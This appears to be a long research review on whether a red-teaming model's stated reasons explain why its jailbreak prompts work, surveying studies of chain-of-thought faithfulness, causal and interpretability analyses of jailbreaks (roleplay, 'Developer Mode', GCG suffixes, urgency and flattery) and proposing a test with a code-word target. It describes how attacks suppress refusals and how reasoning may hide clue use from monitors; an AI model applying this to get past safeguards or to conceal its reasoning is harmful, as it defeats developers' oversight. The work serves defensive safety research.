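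METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the reasoning as a scratchpad, so if a model needs the scratchpad to do something, the work should appear there. METR objects that the hints in Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, and that multiple-choice questions let models guess.

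METR's researchers instead gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial and others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the researchers found only three in which it might have neither shown its main steps nor acknowledged the clue. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not.

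This standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model can pass by showing the right calculation even if its output falsely claims that the numbers came from a dream. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

Both positions can be right, because Barez and colleagues want to know what caused an answer, while METR wants to detect a particular behaviour. Reading an attacker's reasoning might reliably reveal that the attacker copied a sample attack, even if the reasoning gave a false account of why. METR's strongest result applies only when the model needs to reason in writing. An attack that builds on several of the target's replies may well require written reasoning, but a model could write a message from a hurried café customer without using its rationale.

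### What carries over to attackers

Most of these tests depend on a short answer that researchers can predict, such as the one name that follows from a changed step in a lookup puzzle. An attacker's exact prompt is harder to predict, because thousands of prompts would fit a plan to flatter the café's chatbot. Researchers could still apply flip-to-target to the feature the plan names. They would change the plan from urgency to flattery and predict that the prompt will flatter the chatbot and drop the deadline. They would also need to know how often the attacker flatters chatbots without that change. If 30% of its prompts did so under the original plan and 80% under the new one, the change of plan would account for the increase of 50 percentage points.

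Even then, the prediction would cover only part of the prompt. The customer might still mention a birthday, though the new plan would fit a prompt without one equally well. A successful test would show that the rationale controls the feature it names, but not that it explains the rest of the wording.

It is hard to predict whether an attacker's rationale would influence its prompt more or less than a question-answering model's reasoning influences its answer. A model may settle on a multiple-choice answer before it starts to reason, but it is less likely to have settled every sentence of a long prompt, so the rationale may influence the result more. But the attacker's instructions and earlier attempts can also affect the prompt directly. If PAIR's instructions call for role-play, the attacker may keep using it after someone edits the rationale, much as Qwen3-235B kept working from the program.

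Who can run such tests depends on their access to the model. Han and colleagues found that some providers of closed models block edits to the reasoning, and that the models often treated inserted reasoning as text from the user. Activation patching requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers could test an attacker built on an open model such as Qwen3-8B, but only OpenAI could do the same with GPT-Red.

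Even if an attacker passed all of these tests, its rationale would explain only why it wrote the prompt. As in the code-word example, an attacker can follow its plan in every prompt while the strategy has little effect on the target, and only tests on the target would show this.

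## What studies of the target model say about why attacks succeed

Some researchers look for readable features of the prompt, such as its tone or a particular word, that change the target's response. Others look inside the target for the activations that separate a refusal from a harmful answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal research on model security, describes this internal work as finding the layers, representations or neurons responsible for a safety outcome. Neither group uses quite the same terms as an attacker, so their findings need some translation before anyone can compare them with the attacker's stated reasoning.

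### Inferring causes from 35,000 attacks

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Causal Analyst, a system meant to identify which human-readable features of a prompt directly cause a harmful answer. The researchers combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They described each prompt by 37 features, including its length, the number of steps in the task and whether it gives the model an admirable character to play. Simple programs measured some features, and GPT-4o labelled those that needed judgement. The researchers also sorted the responses into five types, including harmful answers, warnings and refusals.

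Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from existing data which variables influence which others. The result is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Causal Analyst uses a language model to encode each prompt and a neural network to propose the arrows. The researchers used prior knowledge to rule out almost two-thirds of the possible arrows in advance. The final graph has 213 arrows, while two standard algorithms found 174 and 381 in the same data.

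Pan and colleagues name the admirable character and the number of task steps as primary causes of harmful answers. However, they list the same five leading direct causes for harmful answers as for answers that contain warnings. A response can be harmful and still contain a warning, which may explain the overlap. Still, the lists don't help a developer identify what separates a harmful answer from a cautious one, which they need to know to explain why an attack succeeded.

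The team tested the graph by shuffling the data, so that the features no longer matched the responses, and training the system again. The new graph had only 78 arrows, compared with 213 in the original, and the two graphs differed by 135 arrows. Since 213 − 78 = 135, all 78 arrows must also have been in the original. They may be links among the features, which the shuffling could leave intact. The other 135 arrows depend on the real pairing of prompts with responses, but ordinary correlations would too, so the test cannot show that the arrows are causal.

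A second test is more informative because it changes the prompts. The team trained a model to rewrite failed prompts by strengthening the features that the graph identified as causes. On their own data, success rose by 0.7 points (Llama 3) to 4.4 points (Qwen). Padding the prompts to a similar length with meaningless tokens raised success by about one point at most, so length alone does not explain the gains. Some gains on public test sets were larger, such as Baichuan2's rise from 11.0% to 26.8% on one of them. But a model that rewrites a prompt can change many things besides the intended feature, and the study lacks a comparison with equally thorough rewrites that strengthened features the graph treats as irrelevant.

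The dataset also reveals less about the templates than its size suggests, because many of the features describe the template and there are only 100 templates. If templates with an admirable character also tended to set long tasks, sending them with more requests to more models would not separate the effects of the two features.

Causal Analyst can also identify only the features on its list as causes, and the list does not include urgency. If urgency made messages work, the graph might instead show the cause as a commanding tone, which often accompanies urgency, or show no cause at all. A rationale that cites urgency could therefore be right even though urgency does not appear in the graph.

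To explain a particular success, the system gives the graph to GPT-4o, which writes an account of how the prompt's details led to the response. Pan and colleagues consider these accounts more insightful than those GPT-4o writes without the graph, and they show an example of each. But the explanation at this last step is another model's rationale, and they do not test it by removing the details GPT-4o cites to see whether the response changes.

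### Removing words and running the prompt again

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) test one prompt at a time by replacing words with underscores and checking whether the output still has some property, such as toxicity or a political slant. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they run every version 10 or 100 times and have a classifier score the outputs. An explanation is a set of words for which masking all of them brings the score below a chosen threshold, but masking only some of them would not.

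In one experiment, the prompt was a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. OLMo, a small open model, continued it with a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. Masking either "Trump" or "accusation" reduced the count to 0, and masking "to" reduced it to 1. Each word is a correct explanation because the output would probably have been different without it. An attacker that credited only one of them would be right but incomplete, and few writers would think of crediting "to".

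Llama 3.1 also leaned right in 8 of 10 runs on that headline, but its explanations only partly overlapped with OLMo's. Masking "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning runs to 3, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. These differences fit the earlier finding that attacks often fail to transfer between targets.

Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the 20 words most strongly associated with right-leaning output mattered in headlines they had not yet used. They chose 100 headlines that were rich in these words. OLMo's continuations leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4%.

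This is a problem for explanations that name a strategy, because a strategy depends on a prompt's meaning. If replacing a word with a synonym changes the result, the meaning was not the whole cause. The headline experiment did not test replacing other words, but a similar experiment on stories included a comparable control. Paraphrasing the sentences that the method identified lowered the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

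The toxicity experiment by Goethals and colleagues is their closest to red teaming. Prompts from a public collection led OLMo to produce toxic text 0.6% of the time. The researchers then had another model write new prompts, each built around five given words. The rate was 2.3% when those words came from the prompts that had most often led to toxic text, and 3.0% when they came from the explanations. The researchers suggest that the explanations are arguably the more useful source for a red team.

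Both groups of new prompts had higher rates than the original collection, but the 0.7-point difference between them is too small to show that it helps to know which words in a bad prompt mattered. The rates varied widely from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 13.6 and 15.7 points. With 100 prompts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.4 to 4.8 points.

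Rare behaviour also makes it easy to find false explanations. One prompt led to toxic text in 6 of OLMo's 100 runs, and a word counted as an explanation if masking it brought the number below 5. If the true rate was 6% and masking had no effect, the number would still fall below 5 about 28% of the time. Masking the words that the researchers list for this prompt brought it down to 0 or 1, which is much less likely to happen by chance. A red team applying the method to an attack that rarely works would also need to be careful about small changes.

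Some successful prompts contain no strategy. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the attacks from a red-teaming contest into families of techniques, and it includes a separate category for participants who succeeded by simply making the request. A judge looking for a strategy in such a prompt might still mistakenly report one.

### One weakness or several

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether successful attacks all change the target in the same way. If they did, the choice of strategy would matter less, and a developer could look for a single fix. The study used 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict at the end of the prompt, before the model began to respond, whether the attack would succeed. The probes were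 right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine of them and tested the probes on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the target.

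The probes may also have transferred poorly because they learned to recognise which method had produced a prompt. Success rates varied greatly between methods, so this could let a probe do well on familiar methods. It would then fail on an unfamiliar one even if all the methods worked in the same way. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

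They also used the probes to alter the models' activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the activations toward what a probe associated with success made the models comply more often, and pushing the opposite way made the models comply less. Probes that could combine features in non-linear ways produced the most effective changes. The probes had therefore captured something that affects compliance. But the requests contained no attack, so the test does not show that any particular attack method had succeeded by changing those activations.

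The clearest case of a distinct mechanism involves prompts that nobody could explain in words, the gibberish strings that GCG produces. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied these strings in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text as it processes each new position. In Gemma 2, the strings dominated the attention at the last few positions before the reply, so the request had little influence there. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the strings to those positions, nearly all the attacks failed.

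A rationale that cites urgency or authority does not describe that mechanism. A readable prompt could in principle succeed partly through it, whatever rationale the red-teaming model gave. But the handwritten attacks in the study dominated the final positions much less than the gibberish did, so this is probably not why prose attacks usually succeed.

Roleplay seems to work differently. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, and ran both with and without a surrounding roleplay. They measured how far the target's activations still separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones:

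share retained = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and δ is the same difference with roleplay. The numerator measures how far δ points in the direction of r. A value near 1 means the separation along r is about as strong as it was without roleplay, and a value near 0 means little of it remains.

Across three model families, the separation stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened at the positions just before the reply. So the target still represented the request as harmful in these attacks, but this had less influence on its answer. If an attacker's rationale was that a story would disguise the request, that rationale might have been wrong even though the prompt succeeded, because the target still detected the harmful request.

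### Restoring a refusal from the inside

Comparisons across many attacks can miss what made a particular prompt work. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduced LOCA, a method that looks for a small set of changes inside the target model that would have made one successful attack fail.

LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break the target's activations down into many simpler features. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to requests for computer code and another to violent requests.

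Suppose the café's chatbot refuses a plain question about next week's dish but names it for a hurried customer. LOCA would compare the two prompts as follows:

1. It runs both prompts and records the activations at one layer of the chatbot.
2. It lines the prompts up token by token, repeating tokens from the shorter one to fill the gaps.
3. For every token and feature, it estimates how much closer the chatbot would come to refusing the hurried customer if that feature had its value from the plain question.
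4. It makes the single change with the best estimate, then estimates the remaining changes again, because one change can alter the effect of another.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the first token of the reply matches the first token of the refusal, or until it reaches a limit such as 20 changes.

The estimate in step 3 is a product:

estimated effect = (sensitivity of the mismatch to the feature) × (feature's value in the plain question − its value in the attack)

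The mismatch is the difference between the two prompts' probabilities for the first token of the reply. A feature ranks high only if the reply is sensitive to it and it differs between the prompts. This makes LOCA better suited to finding causes than a method that lists the features that changed the most.

On average, LOCA needed about six changes on Llama-3.1-8B, nine on Gemma 3, ten on Qwen 3 and twelve on Gemma 2. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 changes. LOCA's sets of changes may not be the smallest possible, because the method picks the best next change at each step and never goes back to try other combinations.

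These figures also depend on treating the first token as a sign of refusal. In about 10% of the Llama pairs, the successful attack and the refused request led to replies that began with the same word. A reply can begin with "I cannot" and still comply. When the researchers checked complete replies for 50 Llama cases after all 20 changes, LOCA again did better than the other methods.

LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens at random, which they found counterintuitive. They suggest that most tokens in a refused request may carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. If so, LOCA's changes may work by adding a general push toward refusal. The changes would then show how someone could have stopped the attack, but not necessarily what the attack had altered to succeed.

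Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, also tried to restore refusals but failed. For each of 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, they built a graph of which internal features influenced which others and compared it with the graph for a harmless prompt. Only four of the attacks succeeded. They then correlated four measures of the difference between the graphs with whether each attack succeeded.

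| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the strength of the main paths through the graph | 0.461 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Number of new features | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Number of weakened features | −0.127 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks reroute the model's computation rather than switch off its safety features. The p-value of 0.010 would remain barely significant after the usual correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

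With only four successes, the result also depends heavily on each one. In the case with the most rerouting, the reply begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language", but the researchers counted it as a success because longer versions went on to give technical content. Counting it as a refusal would lower the correlation to about 0.32 and raise the p-value to about 0.09.

The researchers found a clearer pattern among 11 attacks that shifted gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. All four successes were in this group, and all four had more rerouting than any of the seven failures. But the researchers defined the group after seeing the results, and they added one successful attack that their sorting rule had put elsewhere. They then tried 500 more pairs, each matching a harmless prompt with an attack on an unrelated topic. The measure was zero for every pair because the two graphs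 had no paths in common, so these pairs could not test the finding.

To test for causes, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features whose activity had increased most in each successful attack. None of the four targets went back to refusing. The researchers think the attacks' effects were spread over many features that could substitute for one another. They acknowledge that they may also have chosen the wrong features, since a feature can be very active without affecting the reply. LOCA's results on a later Llama model make that more plausible, because a handful of changes was enough to restore refusal when the method chose them by their estimated effect. The two studies used different models and types of change, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

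### Reading the internal features

Even when changing a model's internals restores a refusal, researchers still have to interpret the change. In a case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a successful attack that told Llama it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes at a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for code. They concluded that the attack had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request look like a harmless programming question.

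At an earlier layer, the same attack needed five changes, and the explanation was harder to follow. The first change weakened a feature that responds to generic text. The researchers took this as evidence that the model treated making up an answer as harmless, because the change was at a token in an instruction about fabricating information. But in their appendix, they describe the feature as having "no clear pattern". Other changes weakened a feature related to newsletters and logins, and one that responds to full stops in texts about chemical companies.

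The last change brought the refusal back by strengthening a feature that responds to harmless questions. If the feature's label were accurate, strengthening it should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja write that they probably could not interpret the feature correctly, and that reading the early layers was slow and prone to error.

The location of a change also does not show which part of the text made the target comply. In Llama's middle layers, LOCA mostly chose punctuation and the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. By those layers, such tokens can carry information from all the text before them, so a change at a full stop may affect information from any of the earlier words rather than from the full stop itself.

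Setting specific numbers inside the model to chosen values changed its reply, and that is the solid part of an internal explanation. The labels on those numbers are less certain, because each is a person's summary of the texts that activate the number. Like a rationale, a label can sound plausible and fit the case but still be wrong.

### When two explanations are the same

Suppose an attacker attributes the café chatbot's mistake to the urgency of a message, while an internal analysis finds that the message activated a feature for routine, harmless requests. These could be parts of the same explanation if the urgency activated the feature. If the mention of a birthday activated it instead, the analysis would count against the attacker's rationale.

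To find out whether the stated reasoning explains the attack, researchers need to test whether urgency changed the feature and whether the feature changed the answer. They can't tell from the words alone, because almost any persuasive strategy could be said to make a request look harmless. If they removed the urgency from the message and kept everything else, the feature could change, the answer could change, or both or neither could.

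| Harmless-request feature | Chatbot's answers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens | Gives away the dish less often | Urgency mattered, perhaps by way of this feature |
| Stays the same | Gives away the dish less often | Urgency mattered, but in some other way |
| Weakens | Stay the same | Urgency affected the feature, but neither was decisive for this message |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | Urgency did not matter; the feature still might, because of something else in the message |

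The first result is not enough to connect the two explanations, because urgency might affect the feature and the answer separately. The researchers would also have to leave the urgent wording in place and weaken only the feature. If the chatbot then kept the secret about as often as it did without the urgent wording, urgency probably worked through that feature.

In their case study, Kumar and Ahuja showed that a feature for code requests affected the reply, and they inferred that the words about "Developer Mode" had activated it. They did not test this by removing those words to see whether the feature weakened. The inference is reasonable, since developers write code, but LOCA compares the whole attack with the plain request, and the two differed in much more than that phrase.

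A red-teaming model's rationale and an explanation based on the target model's internal features can both be true but call for different fixes. If urgency, flattery and mentions of a birthday all activate a feature labeled "harmless request" in the target, a rationale that attributes one message's success to urgency is correct, but training the target on urgent messages would leave it open to the other two approaches. The internal explanation is more useful to the developer here because it covers all three, provided the feature's label is accurate.

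Conversely, Kumar and Ahuja expect that one strategy may work through different internal features for different kinds of harmful request. If so, a red-teaming model that gave roleplay as its reason each time would be grouping several weaknesses under one label. If Kirch and colleagues' results do reflect separate mechanisms, developers also could not assume that a fix for one attack method would work against another.

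Some rationales conflict more directly with the evidence from the target. The stated rationale may be that the prompt hides its purpose, while the target's activations still mark the request as harmful, as in the roleplay experiments. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work that found such activations in 90% of successful jailbreaks, but their own case study describes a request that had come to resemble a harmless one. These findings may apply to different attacks, or to different places in the same prompt, since the harmfulness signal can be strong at the request and weak just before the reply. In the second case, the rationale would be wrong about the activations at the request but could be nearly right about the information that reaches the answer.

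### Whether any of these studies tested a rationale

These studies explain why targets gave way, but none of the teams compared their findings with a red-teaming model's stated reasons why its prompt should work. There seems to be no published study that does. Pan and colleagues used templates, Kirch and colleagues applied a fixed set of attack methods, and Kumar and Ahuja took their attacks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. Goethals and colleagues mostly studied headlines and story prompts. Wagle and colleagues worked with pairs of contrasting prompts, and GCG's strings come from an optimisation process that states no reasons.

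Chowdhury and colleagues come closest because they connect parts of a readable prompt to changes inside the target. They divided each roleplay into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, then ran all eight combinations of including or omitting each part. This shows, for example, what the persona adds when the scenario is already there. The persona's effect depended on the other parts, and a part that did little alone could have a large effect in combination. Urgency behaved similarly in the code-word example.

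The team then tested whether a part of the prompt worked by changing the activations just before the reply. They kept the complete prompt but replaced those activations with ones recorded when the part was missing. Reversing selected changes in this way, or by shifting the activations by an average difference, brought refusals back. Such evidence could connect a verbal explanation to an internal one, because it links words a person can read to a change in the target's answer.

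But the researchers wrote the four main roleplays themselves, so there was no rationale to check. Each part was a fixed block of text, and the researchers attribute its measured effect only to the block as a whole. If removing the persona restored a refusal, the persona could have worked because of the idea of playing a character, the length of the passage, or some phrase in it. An attacker would usually mention only the idea in its rationale.

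## An experiment that would test the explanation directly

No published study seems to have checked an attacker's rationales against the causes of its successes. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* judges a diagnosis only by whether the next attack works. *BenchTrace* (2026) scores explanations as right or wrong, but the software agents it tests explain their own failures. Agents were significantly better at avoiding a repeat only if they noticed the failure, found the step where it happened and diagnosed the cause. Those that found the right step but misdiagnosed the cause tended to do worse.

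A team could run the missing experiment with the code-word target, which is told to keep a word secret. The team would choose a new random word for each run to rule out lucky guesses, and a program could search the reply for the word. The team would then swap the attacker's rationale, edit its prompts in two ways, and compare its explanations with an outsider's.

### Swapping the rationale

The team stops the attacker after it writes a rationale about urgency, replaces that rationale with one about flattery, and lets it continue. The result meets the flip-to-target criterion if more prompts flatter the target and fewer appeal to urgency. The replacement should come from another of the attacker's runs, since a model may ignore text that doesn't read like its own.

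For comparison, the team also needs prompts written after a reworded version of the original rationale, and prompts written after none.

An experiment on harmless tasks suggests that removing the rationale is no substitute for swapping it for another. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied systems in which a language model improves a prompt using feedback on the answers it produced. When they deliberately put false "correct" answers into the feedback, accuracy did not fall significantly on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic, but accuracy on the logic puzzles fell when they left the correct answers out altogether. They think the feedback mostly led to general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely to lessons from a particular question. An attacker could likewise do worse without a rationale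 but just as well with a false one.

The team should also record how often the swapped prompts obtain the code word. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), all eight persuasion strategies made people more likely to sign a petition, and their effects were fairly similar in size. If a target responds the same way, a rationale naming any of the eight will seem confirmed, even though another strategy would have worked about as well.

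### Removing the named feature and adding it

Suppose a successful message mentions a deadline, gives the sender's job title and thanks the target, and the model attributes its success only to urgency. An editor makes one copy without the deadline and another without the job title, cutting about the same number of words from each. If both copies do equally badly, any cut of that size might weaken the message, and the result doesn't show that urgency mattered more than any other detail.

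*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) shows how to do this kind of editing carefully. It uses 489 questions, each with nine passages arguing for a wrong answer. The edits removed the wrong answer's name from the passages, under rules that kept each change small and local. The analysis included all 4,401 passages, whether or not they had persuaded a model. The edits made every model less likely to choose a wrong answer, but the passages still often persuaded the models, so naming the answer helped but was not necessary.

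*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a rationale in this way. The researchers had models judge whether an image would persuade people of a message, then altered the visual evidence that the rationale cited and checked whether the verdict changed. Training on more varied rationales made the models' explanations fit the images and verdicts better, but made the verdicts somewhat less responsive to such changes. A red-teaming model's rationale could likewise fit its prompt well and still have little to do with whether the prompt works.

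The team would then add a deadline to prompts that failed, and a neutral sentence of equal length to other copies of the same prompts. If the deadline helps more than the neutral sentence, urgency also works outside the prompts that originally succeeded. If removing urgency makes successful prompts fail but adding it doesn't make failed ones succeed, its effect probably depends on something else in the successful prompts.

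Choosing prompts by their results can make an edit appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose every prompt obtains the word in 40% of runs, with or without urgency. If the team removes the urgency from prompts that succeeded on their first run and tries again, success appears to drop from 100% to 40%. If it adds urgency to prompts that failed, success appears to rise from 0% to 40%. To avoid this, the team has to rerun the unedited prompts alongside the edited ones and leave the first run out of the comparison.

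Goethals and colleagues ran every version of a prompt repeatedly for a similar reason, but *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) reports that several mainstream jailbreak benchmarks sample each prompt only once.

### Keeping the failed attempts

Looking only at successes also makes common strategies seem effective. If an attacker mentions a deadline in 80% of its prompts and deadlines have no effect, about 80% of its successes will still mention one.

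*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes a real example, a system that rewrites the presentation of scientific papers to get better reviews from AI reviewers. The paper also records which strategies each round of rewriting used.

| Strategy | Share of first successful rounds that used it | Success rate of all rounds that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the list of contributions | 87.2% | 36.8% |
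| Expanding the discussion | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| Repositioning the related work | 44.7% | 49.3% |

The success rate across all rounds was 30.8%. Of the three strategies, improving the list of contributions had the lowest success rate when used, although it had the most first successes. Even the last column doesn't show which strategies caused the successes, because one round could use several, and some may have been used more often on papers that were easy to improve.

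*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which a language model labelled the strategies in every attempt. The researchers grouped the labels into 27 strategies and found an average of four per attempt, so a rationale that names one strategy may often leave out several others. The most successful strategies also differed by target model and by task. The code-word experiment therefore needs several targets and should report the results for each before averaging them.

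One of those targets should have a known weakness. The team could train it to reveal the word whenever a message mentions a deadline, then check whether the editing tests identify urgency as the cause. If the tests miss this weakness, their failure to find an effect of urgency on an ordinary target would be weak evidence that there is none.

The team should also test both an attacker that sees only success or failure and one that reads the target's replies, because the feedback may affect how accurate an attacker's explanations are. In *Honest Lying* (2026), agents that learned only whether they had passed or failed often kept relying on mistaken explanations of their failures. The paper attributes this to the feedback, which gave them too little information to find the cause.

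### Comparing the rationale with an outsider's explanation

Even a correct rationale may tell a developer only what another reader could work out from the prompt. The comparison with an outsider goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson on how well people explain their own behaviour.

In one of their studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel, some without its description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact the students reported. But 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have. This is close to the editing test proposed here, with a person's explanation in place of the model's rationale.

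Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison more systematic. Students read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Another group, who never saw the application, guessed the influence of each detail from a brief description. The table gives the correlations.

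| Rating | Readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same general theories about what influences people. Those theories were right about intelligence and wrong about the rest. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

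The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five details, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that in some of their studies the detail they varied may have been necessary but not sufficient, in which case people could have been right that something else mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects to treating agreement with outsiders as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking, since two people can reach the same answer by different routes.

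More recent work has found self-reports to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, then say how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted a person's choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies. Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy had lower correlations than the people who made them, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

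An attacker may have a similar advantage in explaining its own prompt. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, which sceptics have confused with its causes. If so, an attacker could know that it was following a plan to use urgency without knowing what led it to that plan.

The dispute about introspection matters less when explaining the target's behaviour, because the attacker cannot introspect on the target. If a model that reads only the prompt can explain that behaviour as well as the attacker's rationale does, the developer gains nothing from the rationale, however much the attacker knows about itself.

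The team would give a finished prompt to an outsider, a fresh copy of the attacker model, and ask why the prompt should work. Using the same model keeps ability equal. A different model would then predict how often several new targets will reveal the word, both for the original prompt and for its edited copies. It would do this once without an explanation, once with the attacker's rationale and once with the outsider's explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar before-and-after test, in which people were told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

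If the attacker has seen the target's earlier replies, the team needs a second outsider that sees them too. If the attacker's rationale is better than the explanation based on the prompt alone, but only as good as the one from the outsider with the replies, its advantage comes from having seen those replies.

The predictions should be success rates, because nobody can reliably predict a single run of a prompt that works 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured this limit for Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested. Its explanations removed 35.6% of prediction errors, but its answers varied so much that even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have removed only 77.8%. They also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. So even if rationales improve predictions on average, some could still lead a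 developer to work on the wrong weakness.

### Judges, coders and predictions

Finding the code word in a reply is easier than judging whether an answer is harmful, but a program may still miss a word that the target spells out or translates. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* avoids most such problems by having its judge inspect what the agent changed in a simulated environment. With a less reliable judge, the measured difference between two groups of prompts shrinks:

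measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of successes missed − share of failures wrongly counted)

If the judge had the error rates of PAIR's classifier (47% and 7%), a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6 points. The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both groups. If replies to urgent messages are shorter and the judge misclassifies short replies more often, its errors alone can produce a difference, so people should check a random sample of replies from each group.

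The coders who decide which strategies each prompt contains should not see the rationale, the experimental condition or the result, because a person who expects urgency will tend to find it. The TreeTeaming checker that Li and colleagues used is given the intended strategy. For the rationale swap, it would be better for coders to choose from a list of strategies without being told which one was intended.

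The team should also write down its predictions before running any prompt, because rationales can be vague. After seeing the results, the team could interpret a plan to "build rapport" as referring to a greeting, a joke or a thank-you, whichever turned out to matter. For each rationale, the team would record the feature it names, the edit that removes that feature and the smallest change in success that would count as support.

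### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose urgent prompts succeed 60% of the time and the same kind of prompts without urgency succeed 50% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. For two separate groups of prompts, each run once, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

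The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 prompts per group. Telling 60% from 55%, as in the code-word example, would take about 1,530 per group. Detecting a 10-point difference with PAIR's classifier as the judge would take about 1,600 per group.

Comparing each prompt with its own edited copy can reduce these numbers. A pair is informative only if the two copies give different results. The number of pairs needed is:

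pairs = 7.84 × [share of pairs that differ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Pairs that differ | Only the original succeeds | Only the edited copy succeeds | Pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | About 385 | About 770 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | About 230 | About 460 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | About 150 | About 300 |

In every row, urgency raises the success rate by 10 points. In the first row, the results for the two copies are independent, so pairing saves nothing. Pairing saves more when some prompts nearly always work and others nearly always fail, because it removes those differences from the comparison. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, to compare text editing with patching.

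Running each copy several times further reduces the number of prompts needed, but may increase the total number of runs. Suppose that a target's randomness adds a variance of 0.15 to each run, and that the effect of removing urgency varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. The experiment would then need about 250 prompts and 500 runs with one run per copy, or about 40 prompts and 840 runs with ten. Repetition is worthwhile if prompts are harder to edit carefully than to run. But even 1,000 runs of one prompt cannot establish that a strategy works in general, because they are evidence only about that prompt.

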